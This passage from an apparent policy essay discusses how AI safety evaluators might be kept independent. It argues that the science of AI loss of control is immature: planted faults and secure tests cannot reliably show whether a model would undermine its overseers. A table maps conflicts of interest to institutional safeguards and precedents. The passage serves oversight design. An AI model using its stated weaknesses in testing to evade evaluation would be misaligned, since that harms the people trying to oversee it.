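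Finally, the science of AI loss of control is less settled than the chemistry of sarin. Cotra describes it as nascent, with no agreed way to measure whether a model might try to undermine the people in charge of it. Two rival institutes could run the same secure test, get the same score and still disagree about whether the model was dangerous. Planted faults don't solve this, because they show only that a tester can find the kinds of fault somebody thought to plant.

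### Matching the separation to the conflict

| Conflict | Separation that addresses it | Precedent | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials steer what the evaluator tests | Statute with a fixed term and a protected budget | Britain's National Audit Office | An American president may be able to dismiss the head anyway |
| A company or a foreign government withholds a model | Legal power to demand access, or evaluators inside the company | EU AI Act; resident inspectors at American nuclear weapons plants | A developer can avoid the market or end the arrangement |
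| An agency that wants to use a model sets the danger threshold | Civilian body sets it, with the agency's advice on record | NIST's reforms after Dual_EC_DRBG | The civilian body may be unable to judge the advice |
| A company chooses a lenient auditor | Clearinghouse accredits and assigns auditors | Auditing of public companies' accounts | Companies can decline to join |
| Testers favour their own country's models | Second tester from a country with different interests; planted faults | OPCW's designated laboratories and control samples | More disputes, and controls that testers may recognise |
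| A government hides results its spies could use | Duty to publish, visible redactions and an outside reviewer | METR's terms with Anthropic, which lack the outside reviewer | The reviewer belongs to the same state |
| The armed forces judge a system they want quickly | Test office outside the chain of purchase | The Pentagon's operational test office | A defence secretary can halve its staff |
| A rival fears that inspection is a cover for spying | Secure hardware that reveals only an agreed answer | The British–Norwegian information barrier | Someone has to build the chip, and untested models stay hidden |
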